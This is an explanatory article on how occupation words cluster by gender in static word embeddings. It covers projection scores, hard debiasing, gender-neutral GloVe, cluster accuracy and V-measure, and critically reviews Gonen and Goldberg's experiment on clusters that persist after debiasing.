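# Occupation words clustered by gender in embedding space: what the clusters show and how far they are evidence of bias

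## Word embeddings, the gender direction and clustering

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. This lets software compare words numerically, and during the 2010s embeddings became common in programs for web search, sentiment analysis and reading CVs. When a program groups occupation words by how close their vectors are, "nurse" and "receptionist" often land in the same group and "captain" in a different one.

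When an algorithm sorts occupation words into two clusters that look male and female, the split may reflect the text used to train the embedding, who holds the jobs, or what people think of those jobs. It may also reflect how a researcher chose the words and labelled the clusters. Telling these explanations apart requires some geometry.

Most of the research on this question concerns static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Language models, which compute a new vector each time a word occurs, have since replaced them in many uses, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, still has a chapter on embeddings.

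### How a static embedding comes from text

The best-known embedding in this literature comes from word2vec, a tool whose main method Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe. Every word starts with arbitrary numbers. A program then runs through a large body of text, and at each word it uses that word's vector to predict the words a few places to either side. When the prediction is poor, the program shifts the vectors slightly to improve it. In the basic version, the predicted probability of finding word $o$ near word $w$ is

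$$p(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_u \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

Here $v_w$ is the vector that becomes the embedding of $w$, $v'_o$ is a second vector used for prediction, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Computing the formula's sum over the whole vocabulary is slow, so Mikolov and colleagues also trained on an easier task, telling a real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random.

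Two words with the same neighbours must yield the same predictions, so training moves their vectors closer together, without using any rule about gender. "Nurse" and "receptionist" can end up close together even if they never share a sentence, as long as both appear near words like "desk", "shift" or "she".

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

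$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers often scale every vector to length 1 first, which makes the cosine equal to the inner product.

Simply counting pairs of words can be a misleading way to find out which jobs a text links to women. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention the gender they think the reader won't assume. Judged by that count, nursing would look like a man's job. The embedding draws on all the words that appear around "nurse", and in it "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

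### The gender direction and the projection score

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" therefore represents something like "capital of". By the same logic, subtracting "he" from "she" should isolate something like gender, and the direction of this difference is called the gender direction.

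A gender direction based on a single pair of words is unreliable because words have other uses, as in "man a station" or "grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, made up of pronouns such as "she" and "he", nouns such as "daughter" and "son", the adjectives "female" and "male", and one pair of first names, Mary–John. They computed the ten differences and extracted their first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. This component accounted for most of the variation, and for far more than the first component of ten random vectors would. Papers use both the single pair and the principal component to define the gender direction, sometimes within the same study.

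The projection score of a word is its inner product with the gender direction. For the single pair this is

$$\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{she} - \vec{he}) = \vec{w} \cdot \vec{she} - \vec{w} \cdot \vec{he}$$

which, with all vectors at length 1, is the word's cosine similarity to "she" minus its cosine similarity to "he". The subtraction matters. "Nurse" lies fairly close to "woman", but it also lies fairly close to "man", since all three words are about people, and only the gap between the two similarities suggests an association with gender. Some papers subtract in the other order, which flips the sign and changes nothing else.

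Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this score for occupation words in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. They left out words like "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. The three occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, followed by librarian, socialite and hairdresser. The three furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper and protege, followed by philosopher, captain and architect. The lists look like familiar stereotypes, and the researchers checked them against crowd workers' ratings. "Socialite" is hardly an occupation, though, and the lists also reflect the news text used for training. "Skipper" probably ranks so high because news writers use it for the captains of sports teams.

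To get one figure for a whole embedding, the 2016 paper defines direct bias, the tendency of gender-neutral words to lie closer to words of one gender than to words of the other. Its measure is an average over a set $N$ of neutral words, with $g$ as the gender direction:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strictly the measure treats overlap with the gender direction. At $c = 0$ any overlap counts in full, while at $c = 1$ each word counts in proportion to its overlap. With $c = 1$ and 327 occupation words, the result was 0.08.

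Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. However, vectors scattered at random in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, and 0.08 is higher than that but less than double. This comparison is rough because real embeddings are not scattered evenly. The average also combines strongly gendered words like "homemaker" with many that hardly lean either way, and because it ignores the sign, it doesn't show which way the words lean. The ordering of the words is better evidence of stereotype than the size of the average.

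### Words gendered by definition and by stereotype

A high projection score is a fault in some words but not in others. "Waitress" should lie toward "she" because a waitress is a woman by definition. Men can be nurses, so "nurse" leans female only because of the words that appear near it in text. Both kinds of word can have similar scores, so the gender direction alone does not separate them, and a person has to decide which words are gendered by definition.

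Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to separate gender-specific words from neutral ones. They collected words whose definitions contain terms such as "female", "man" or "wife", reviewed them by hand, and kept 218 as gender-specific. When in doubt, they counted a word as neutral. They then trained a classifier on these 218 words to extend the list to 6,449 entries in the full vocabulary of three million. They call the choice subjective. For example, the list includes "maid", "handyman" and "ballerina", which another reader might have counted as neutral, like "nurse". Classifying "nurse" is also complicated because the verb can mean to breastfeed, and a static embedding has only one vector for both senses.

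### Hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe

Debiasing means changing an embedding, or its training, to reduce a chosen measure of gender association. The 2016 method, hard debiasing, uses a gender direction and a list of neutral words to change an already trained embedding in three steps.

1. Find the gender direction $g$ from the ten word pairs, as above.
2. Neutralise. For each neutral word, subtract the part of its vector that lies along $g$, then stretch what remains back to length 1: $\vec{w}_{new} = (\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g) \,/\, \lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g \rVert$. The projection of "nurse" on $g$ is now exactly zero.
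3. Equalise. For each gendered pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace the parts of the two vectors that lie outside $g$ with their average, and set the two words at equal distances on opposite sides along $g$.

The third step, equalising, is included because paired words differ in more than gender. In the original embedding, "babysit" is much nearer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralising "babysit" would not fully remove that difference. After equalising, every neutral word is equally far from both members of the pair. Equalising also removes the other differences between "grandfather" and "grandmother", including the use of "grandfather" as a verb about regulations. The treated embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

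All of this concerns direct bias. Indirect bias is a separate problem, in which two gender-neutral words lie close together because both are associated with the same gender.

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) intervene earlier, during training. They modify GloVe, which counts how often each word appears near each other word and fits vectors whose inner products match the logarithms of the counts. Gender-neutral GloVe reserves one number in each vector for gender. Training pushes this number toward opposite values for words that are male and female by definition, and adds a penalty when the rest of a neutral word's vector is not perpendicular to the gender direction. Users can keep the reserved number for applications such as medicine, or drop it if they want no gender information.

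Zhao and colleagues also measured how far occupation words project onto the he–she direction in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The average was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for the gender-neutral version and 0.019 for GloVe after hard debiasing. The first figure matches the 0.08 of 2016 only by coincidence, since the embedding and the text were different. The hard-debiased average is probably above zero because a classifier has to pick out the neutral words, and any word it wrongly labels as gendered keeps its gender component. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem as a general criticism of the method.

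### Sorting words into two clusters

The projection score looks at words along one line. Clustering uses the whole vector, and it needs no gender direction. The usual method is k-means, where $k$ is the number of clusters, here two:

1. Choose two starting points as centres.
2. Assign each word to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the words assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no word changes cluster.

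When word vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two words equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so words that are closer by the distance k-means uses also have higher cosine similarity.

Take six occupations with invented positions in two dimensions, and suppose that their gender labels are already known from some other source.

| Word | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 2) | female |
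| receptionist | (2, 1) | female |
| librarian | (4, 4) | female |
| philosopher | (5, 5) | male |
| captain | (6, 3) | male |
| skipper | (7, 4) | male |

The starting centres are the positions of "librarian" (cluster A) and "captain" (cluster B). In the first round, "nurse", "receptionist", "librarian" and "philosopher" are nearer to A, while "captain" and "skipper" are nearer to B. Each centre then moves to the average position of its cluster's words, which is (3, 3) for A and (6.5, 3.5) for B. "Philosopher" is now nearer to B and switches. The centres move again, to about (2.3, 2.3) and (6, 4), and "librarian" switches too. After the centres move to (1.5, 1.5) and (5.5, 4), no word switches and the procedure stops, with "nurse" and "receptionist" in cluster A and the other four words in cluster B.

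The clustering did not use the labels. K-means put "librarian" with the male-labelled words because its nearest neighbour is "philosopher", which could happen in a real embedding if both words often appear near words about books. K-means groups words by the largest differences between their vectors, and gender is only one possible source of those differences.

### Scoring the clusters

Cluster accuracy is the share of words whose cluster matches their gender label. K-means calls its two clusters A and B, and which group gets which letter depends only on the starting centres. The scorer therefore tries both ways of matching clusters to genders and takes the higher score. Five of the six words match with A as female and B as male, and only one matches with the genders swapped, so cluster accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

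Taking the higher figure means that the score cannot fall below 50% with two clusters and two labels, and on short lists it tends to be well above that by chance. A random split of these six words into two groups of three always gives an accuracy of at least 67%, and one time in ten it gives 100%. With 1,000 words, half of each label, a random split gives about 51%. An accuracy of 85% is therefore much less likely to be due to chance on a long list than on a short one.

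Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score that needs no matching of clusters to labels. It combines two properties. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains words of only one label, and completeness is high when all words of one label sit in the same cluster. Both use entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. With $C$ for the labels and $K$ for the clusters,

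$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

In the example, with three female and three male labels, there is one bit of uncertainty about a word's label. Cluster A is pure and B is mixed, so knowing a word's cluster reduces this to 0.54 bits on average, which gives a homogeneity of 0.46. Completeness is 0.50 and the V-measure is 0.48. The same result has an accuracy of 83%, so the two kinds of score should never be compared as if they shared a scale. The V-measure is 0 when every cluster contains the same mix of labels and 1 when clusters and labels match perfectly. Some papers give it as a percentage. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.31% for an embedding after debiasing, which is 0.0031, or practically no agreement between clusters and labels.

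Both scores treat the labels as correct, so what they mean depends on where the labels come from. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), whose clustering experiment set the pattern for later ones, labelled words by their projection scores in the embedding before debiasing. High accuracy in that design means that two measurements of related vectors agree, and neither measurement uses people's opinions of a job or counts of who does it.

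## Why gendered groupings can survive removal of the gender direction

Hard debiasing sets the projection of "nurse" on the gender direction to zero, which removes one of the 300 dimensions in the Google News embedding. K-means compares whole vectors, so whether a group of occupation words survives depends on how much of their similarity came from that one dimension, and for most occupations very little of it did.

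### How removing one direction changes a similarity

Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector into two parts:

$$w = w_g + w_\perp, \qquad w_g = (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gender direction, $w_g$ is the part of the word along it, and $w_\perp$ is everything else. The number $w \cdot g$ is the word's gender component. Take two words $w$ and $v$ of length 1, with gender components $a$ and $b$ and similarity $s$. Because the two parts of each vector are perpendicular, the similarity is a simple sum:

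$$s = ab + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

Neutralising both words discards the term $ab$ and leaves $s - ab$. It also shortens the vectors, to $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-b^2}$, and stretching them back to length 1 divides the inner product by both lengths. The new similarity is

$$s' = \frac{s - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Suppose two occupations have a similarity of 0.40 and gender components of 0.08 each, the average size in the 2016 study. Removing the gender direction subtracts the product of the components, 0.0064, and after rescaling the similarity is about 0.396. With components of 0.30 each, it would fall to about 0.34, but 0.30 is very large for an occupation. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) gives scores of 0.31 for "sister" and −0.22 for "brother", which are gendered by definition.

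Words that lean in opposite directions move closer together because $ab$ is negative. The table also includes such a pair, with an invented starting similarity of 0.20.

| Size of gender components | Same lean, before | Same lean, after | Opposite lean, before | Opposite lean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.341 | 0.20 | 0.319 |

For words that lean 0.08 along the gender direction, removing that direction shrinks the gap between the two kinds of pair only from 0.20 to 0.19. The distances k-means uses barely change, and the groups stay almost the same because the gender direction contributed almost nothing to them. For words that lean 0.30, the gap nearly closes. If these words still form separate groups after hard debiasing, something other than the gender direction must be keeping them apart.

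Gonen and Goldberg observe that "almost by definition" most word pairs keep their previous similarity. This is correct, but it is a weaker explanation of the 92.5% cluster accuracy they found after hard debiasing, because they clustered the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary. The algebra also doesn't cover gender-neutral GloVe, which learns all its vectors from scratch and could in principle put them anywhere.

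### Indirect bias and the measure β

The 2016 paper introduces indirect bias with a thought experiment that removes both words of every gendered pair from the embedding, along with words like "beard" and "uterus". This leaves nothing to measure direct bias against, but "receptionist" is still closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

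To estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a measure called β. In the notation above it is

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{s - s'}{s}$$

or the fraction of the original similarity that disappears along with the gender direction. For the two occupations with similarity 0.40, β is about 1% when the gender components are 0.08 and 15% when they are 0.30.

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the line between "softball" and "football". They also calculated β, which measures how much the gender direction contributes to the similarity between two words. The five occupations nearest the softball end, with their β values for "softball", were "pitcher" (−1%), "bookkeeper" (20%), "receptionist" (67%), "registered nurse" (29%) and "waitress" (35%). The gap between "pitcher" and "receptionist" makes sense because pitchers play softball, while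 receptionists have no particular connection to it.

The percentages are easy to misread, though, because β divides the drop in similarity by the original similarity. Take two words with gender components of 0.20 each. If their similarity is 0.50, removing the gender direction lowers it to 0.48 and β is 4%. If their similarity is 0.05, it falls to 0.01 and β is 79%, although the drop is only 0.04. For "receptionist" and "softball", a β of 67% requires an original similarity of about 0.13 or less, unless one of the words has a gender component above 0.30. Gender may account for most of this weak link. β is not a true share either, since it can be negative, as with "pitcher", and it exceeds 100% when a small positive similarity turns negative.

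After hard debiasing, the top five words at the softball end of the line were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". "Receptionist" and "waitress" had left the top five, but "bookkeeper" had only dropped from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the change promising but acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how much of a similarity is due to gender. β can't serve as one, because it measures only the gender contribution along $g$. The other 80% of the similarity between "bookkeeper" and "softball" could also come from gender if other directions carry it, and there is no other obvious link between the two words.

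### Other directions, curves and first names

Text about women contains words like "husband" and "maternity" as well as "she" and "her", and two occupations that both appear near such words can end up closer together in embedding space. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, call this closeness through shared contexts second-order similarity.

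Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia text with their association in a word2vec embedding trained on it. For 68 stereotyped words, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, and the female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. For 200 random words, the average barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The size of the increase is approximate because putting text and embedding on one scale required two estimated constants, but the contrast with the random words is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute the increase to second-order similarity, meaning similarity between words that share contexts. They measured the increase along gender directions, but shared contexts can affect any part of a vector.

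Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, looked for gender outside the main direction in three static embeddings, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first principal component of the differences between the words in gendered pairs held about 48% of the variance, and it took more than five components to pass 80%. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero. This was almost certain to happen because direct bias is measured along a gender direction, so the result is little help in finding where else gender might be.

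Kresin and colleagues' other result, from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is more informative. WEAT compares how similar two sets of words are to male and to female words. The score fell slowly and unevenly as they removed more components, and no single component strongly affected it. This fits the idea that gender associations are spread over many directions. But Ethayarajh and colleagues show that WEAT can produce an association for a neutral word merely because the male and female comparison words differ in frequency. The later components may also contain differences that have little to do with gender. Still, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) lowered cluster accuracy in *Double-Hard Debias* by removing one further direction before hard debiasing.

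Gendered groupings may also survive because gender differences follow a curve through the embedding, so removing a straight direction leaves part of them in place. The evidence so far is against this explanation. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, got no better results from removing curved structure than from removing straight directions.

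First names may also help gendered groupings survive. News stories and biographies name the people whose jobs they mention, so an occupation word may often appear near "Lisa" or near "Kevin". Only one of the ten pairs behind the 2016 gender direction, Mary–John, consists of names. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) built a gender direction from names alone and found that its inner product with the direction from ordinary word pairs was 0.809, so the two are close but far from identical. Removing the word-pair direction from a vector that points along the name direction would leave about 59% of its length, which is more than enough to keep words grouped. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, and Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested the idea by altering names in the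 training text.

### Shared field of work

The surviving group may be about work, although all of these explanations assume it is about gender. Nurses and receptionists both work in clinics and hospitals and deal with patients and appointments, and the words for them appear in the same sentences about waiting rooms. An embedding trained on text with no pronouns or names would probably still put the two words fairly close together.

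Gonen and Goldberg treat the closeness of "nurse" to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" after debiasing as a sign of remaining bias. "Caregiver" is an awkward example, because caring for people is much of what a nurse does, and an embedding that placed the two words far apart would be worse.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean strongly male in their embedding, but they regard the similarity between the two words as justified by factors other than gender. They think most associations mix gender with other factors in ways that are hard to disentangle. One of their stated aims was to keep associations within stereotyped subjects, such as those among words about fashion or about football. Later critics therefore counted as failures some associations that hard debiasing was meant to preserve.

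Fabris and colleagues make the same argument about search engines. Words from one subject tend to occur together, so their vectors end up close, and a document that answers a query about in vitro fertilisation has to use the vocabulary of gynaecology. They used the gender direction of a word2vec embedding to score queries and documents, and measured how closely the two sets of scores moved together. Even an ideal search engine, returning only documents that human assessors had judged relevant, matched female-leaning queries with female-leaning documents to some extent. Randomly chosen documents showed almost no such match. Some of the ideal engine's match may reflect old habits in news coverage, as Fabris and colleagues acknowledge, but some of it arises because relevant documents use the vocabulary of the query's subject.

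Fabris and colleagues also found that debiasing the embeddings lowered this measure by only 10% to 25% in search systems that rank documents purely by word vectors. They attributed the small reduction to gender information that remains in other directions. Shared subject matter would also limit the reduction, and the percentages alone do not show how much each contributes.

Fields of work can produce gendered clusters because both their staffing and the stereotypes about them are skewed by gender. If four of five health and office occupations have a female label and four of five building and transport occupations have a male label, an algorithm that sorts the words perfectly by field and ignores gender scores a cluster accuracy of 80%.

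Such a grouping could still do harm. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly that a program could learn to favour men from biased hiring records, and then respond to words associated with women even though it is never given an applicant's gender. Words for a field of work would have this effect whatever caused them to cluster. But the remedy is different, because removing a hidden gender signal from "nurse" may take little away from its meaning, while removing the fact that nurses work in hospitals would damage it.

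Shared occupational fields don't explain every grouping either. "Hairdresser" and "nanny" involve little of the same work, and "receptionist" has little to do with "softball". When Yarrabelly and colleagues masked common first names and trained an embedding to mark which words are gendered by definition, "hairdresser" and "nanny" moved apart while "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" stayed close. They infer that the first pair had been close because of gender and the second because their fields overlap. This interpretation is sensible, but it rests on a few words in a two-dimensional plot of an embedding trained on a small body of text.

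### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the embedding or the text behind it.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gender in other directions | The group breaks up when more directions estimated from gendered words are removed |
| Curved structure | The group breaks up under a method that removes curves, after straight-line removal has failed |
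| First names | The group breaks up after retraining on text with names swapped or masked |
| Field of work | The group survives all of these changes, and female- and male-labelled jobs within one field stay mixed |

More than one explanation may be true of the same group, so it is useful to measure how much the group loosens under each change, and whether other groupings loosen too. If removing ten more directions moves "nurse" away from "receptionist" but also from "surgeon" and "hospital", the method has probably removed some medical meaning along with the gender.

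Comparing words for similar jobs also holds field constant, without any retraining. "Hairdresser" and "barber" name much the same work but have opposite gender stereotypes. If "nurse" remains closer to "hairdresser" than to "barber" after hard debiasing, cutting hair cannot be the reason, and gender is the obvious explanation. A single comparison could reflect some other difference between the two words, such as how often each appears in the text. Averaging the difference over many matched pairs would give a fair estimate of how much gender association remains once field is accounted for.

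### The defence of direction removal

Ethayarajh and colleagues view removing the gender direction more favourably. They prove that, under certain conditions, it has the same effect as training on text that is unbiased with respect to a chosen set of word pairs.

The proof starts from the fact that word2vec and GloVe implicitly factorise a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{w,x}$ records how strongly the words $w$ and $x$ occur together. The inner product of $w$ with $x_c$, the second vector that training gives to $x$, called its context vector, approximates $M_{w,x}$. Ethayarajh and colleagues call $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair such as "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two words are equal. The argument then takes three steps:

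1. If the vectors reproduce $M$ exactly, equal entries mean that $w \cdot (x_c - y_c) = 0$, where $x$ and $y$ are the words of the pair.
2. If the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors, this is the same as $w \cdot (x - y) = 0$.
3. Subtracting from $w$ its projection onto the space spanned by the pair differences makes $w$ perpendicular to every $x - y$, so the condition holds for every pair in the set.

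The 2016 procedure departs from these conditions in two ways. It scales all vectors to length 1 before debiasing, which discards information needed to reconstruct $M$, and it removes only the first principal component of the differences instead of everything they span. The theorem also assumes an exact reconstruction, which real embeddings with a few hundred dimensions do not achieve.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute some of the practical failures to the list of words exempted from debiasing. The 2016 classifier that chose those words wrongly marked terms such as "wolf_cub" as gendered by definition and missed "godfather". With that list, debiasing preserved 80.0% of the strongly gender-biased analogies and 16.5% of the appropriate ones. When the researchers used the same removal method but chose the words their own way, it preserved 36.7% of the biased analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate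 ones.

None of this conflicts with the algebra at the start of the section, because the theorem guarantees that "nurse" is equally similar to "man" and "woman", not that "nurse" and "receptionist" become less similar. Keeping the vectors at their original lengths doesn't lower that second similarity, since cosine similarity ignores length. Removing the whole span lowers it somewhat, because every extra direction subtracts its own product of components. Suppose, generously, that the ten pairs span ten perpendicular directions and two occupations have components of 0.08 on all of them, with matching signs. Their similarity would still fall only from 0.40 to about 0.36.

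Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this limit. A word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" need not be unbiased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", since the difference between the words in each pair may point in a different direction. They suggest this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with only a few pairs. Under their theorem, correct removal corresponds to a body of text in which "nurse" is as strongly tied to "man" as to "woman", but in which nurses may still have mostly female names and work alongside receptionists.

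## Clustering the most gendered words before and after debiasing

The best-known evidence that gendered groups survive debiasing is an experiment that Gonen and Goldberg presented in June 2019. They took the words that lean most strongly toward "he" or "she" in an ordinary embedding and clustered them with k-means after debiasing, which still grouped more than 85% of the words correctly by gender. However, most of those words do not name occupations, and their gender labels came from the embedding itself.

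### The experiment and its repetitions

Gonen and Goldberg compared the hard-debiased Google News word2vec embedding with the original, and gender-neutral GloVe with ordinary GloVe trained on the same text. The procedure had five steps.

1. Take the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, and drop any that contain capital letters, digits or punctuation or run to more than 20 characters.
2. Drop the words that the debiasing method itself lists as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". This left 26,189 words for word2vec and 47,698 for GloVe.
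3. Compute each word's projection score in the embedding before debiasing, using the difference between "he" and "she".
4. Keep the 500 words furthest toward "he" and label them male, and keep the 500 furthest toward "she" and label them female.
5. Run k-means with two clusters on the vectors of these 1,000 words, before and after debiasing, and compute the cluster accuracy.

Before debiasing, clustering accuracy was 99.9% for word2vec and 100% for GloVe. After hard debiasing, accuracy for word2vec was 92.5%, with 75 of the 1,000 words in the wrong cluster. For gender-neutral GloVe it was 85.6%, with 144 words in the wrong cluster. A random split would put about 490 in the wrong cluster.

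*Double-Hard Debias* and *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later ran the same test on lists of the same length.

| Embedding and treatment | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, hard debiasing | Gonen and Goldberg | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | *Double-Hard Debias* | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | *Double-Hard Debias* | 100% | 62.1% |
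| GloVe, hard debiasing | Ding and colleagues | 100% | 80.5% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | Gonen and Goldberg | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | Ding and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe without its gender number | *Double-Hard Debias* | 100% | 99.7% |

The scores agree closely before debiasing, including the 99.8% that *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) reports for the news embedding, but they differ widely afterwards. GloVe scores 62.1% after hard debiasing in one study and 80.5% in another, although both seem to have started from the same Wikipedia vectors.

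The choice of gender direction may account for part of this. Hard debiasing removes the principal component of ten word pairs, whereas Gonen and Goldberg, and Ding and colleagues, chose and labelled their words with "he" and "she" alone. The two directions are close but not identical, so a little of the "he"/"she" direction stays in the vectors. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) proposes that clusters persist because of a mismatch of this general kind, between the direction removed and the one along which the bias lies. *Double-Hard Debias*, according to its description of the method, chose words by their similarity to a direction computed from all ten pairs, which would leave no such remainder. It also did not scale the vectors to length 1, which changes the distances k-means uses. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the cause is a guess. But 92.5% is the highest of the four figures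 for hard debiasing, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the amount of bias the method leaves behind.

### Predicting the labels, and a test with names

Gonen and Goldberg also tested whether a program could learn to predict the labels from the debiased vectors. They took the 5,000 most gendered words, 2,500 from each side, and used 1,000 of them to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in a version that can draw curved boundaries. It predicted the labels of the other 4,000 words, where guessing would score 50%. Hard debiasing lowered its accuracy from 98.25% to 88.88%. Its accuracy was 98.65% for ordinary GloVe and 96.53% for gender-neutral GloVe.

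Gender-neutral GloVe has the lower cluster accuracy but the higher classifier accuracy. The two tests can rank the treatments in opposite orders because k-means splits words along the largest difference, while a classifier can also find gender information in small differences. A low cluster accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the gender information has been removed.

The classifier result also replicates better. Ding and colleagues got 90.7% for GloVe after hard debiasing and 98.2% for gender-neutral GloVe. Both are within two percentage points of the 2019 figures, even though Ding and colleagues used a different hard-debiased embedding.

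The last test used WEAT, with first names in place of gendered words. It compared eight female names, such as "Amy" and "Lisa", with eight male names, such as "Kevin" and "Greg", by their similarity to words for family versus career, arts versus mathematics, and arts versus science. After hard debiasing, the p-values for the three comparisons were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467. For gender-neutral GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, although 0.0467 is only just below it.

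These p-values show that an association remains, but not how much of it debiasing removed. *Double-Hard Debias* gives effect sizes, in standard deviations, for similar comparisons in word2vec. Hard debiasing lowered the family and career effect only from 1.89 to 1.80 and the arts and mathematics effect from 1.82 to 1.57, but it nearly halved the arts and science effect, from 1.57 to 0.83. First names lie partly outside the direction that hard debiasing removes, so some remaining association is expected.

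### What the thousand words are about

Gonen and Goldberg list twenty of the words from the news embedding, five from the top and five from the bottom of each side's 500.

| Side | Strongest | Weakest of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Female | petite, mums, bra, breastfeeding, sassy | watchdogs, watercolors, sew, burqa, diets |
| Male | rookie, burly, hero, training_camp, journeyman | teammates, playable, grinning, knee_surgery, impersonation |

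Hardly any of these words are occupations. "Journeyman" once meant a trained craftsman, but in sports news it usually means a player who has moved from team to team. The standard list used for this embedding has 327 occupations, so even if all of them were included, they would make up less than a third of the 1,000 words. Most would not be included, since the average occupation leans only slightly toward either gender. "Mums" is female by definition, but the lists of gendered words omit it.

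The words on each side do share subjects. On the male side, "rookie", "training_camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee_surgery" are all typical of sports reporting. On the female side, "mums" and "breastfeeding" are about family, and "petite", "bra", "sew" and "burqa" are about clothes. K-means might be separating sport from family and fashion, with the gender split only a by-product.

A small calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose a share $t$ of each list belongs to its typical subjects, k-means sorts those words perfectly by subject, and the rest fall into the two clusters at random. The expected accuracy is then

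$$t + \frac{1 - t}{2} = \frac{1 + t}{2}$$

By the count above, 11 of the 20 listed words belong to these subjects, which gives $t = 0.55$. The accuracy would then be about 78%, higher than both hard-debiasing figures in *Double-Hard Debias*. To reach 92.5%, $t$ would have to be 0.85. Sport, family and fashion alone probably don't account for that much, since "grinning", "watchdogs" and "impersonation" belong to none of them. But twenty words from the ends of two lists are a poor sample, and other subjects, such as health or crime, could add to the effect.

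Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, make the same objection in general terms. They suggest that the surviving groups may reflect relations unrelated to gender, such as types of occupation that happen to coincide with stereotypes. They also suggest that the debiasing left some gender associations in place. They conclude that the experiment is not evidence against bias measures based on cosine similarity, which include the one they propose.

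Incomplete debiasing is a weak objection to Gonen and Goldberg, because it is close to what they claim. The point about other relations is harder to answer, and the 2019 experiment does not rule it out. Clustering the sports words on their own would have tested it.

An embedding that keeps "rookie", "teammates" and "training_camp" close together, as Bolukbasi and colleagues intended, also scores as biased in this experiment.

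### Selecting and labelling with one projection

A word's projection score determines both whether it enters the experiment and which label it gets, so the experiment is circular for the scores before debiasing.

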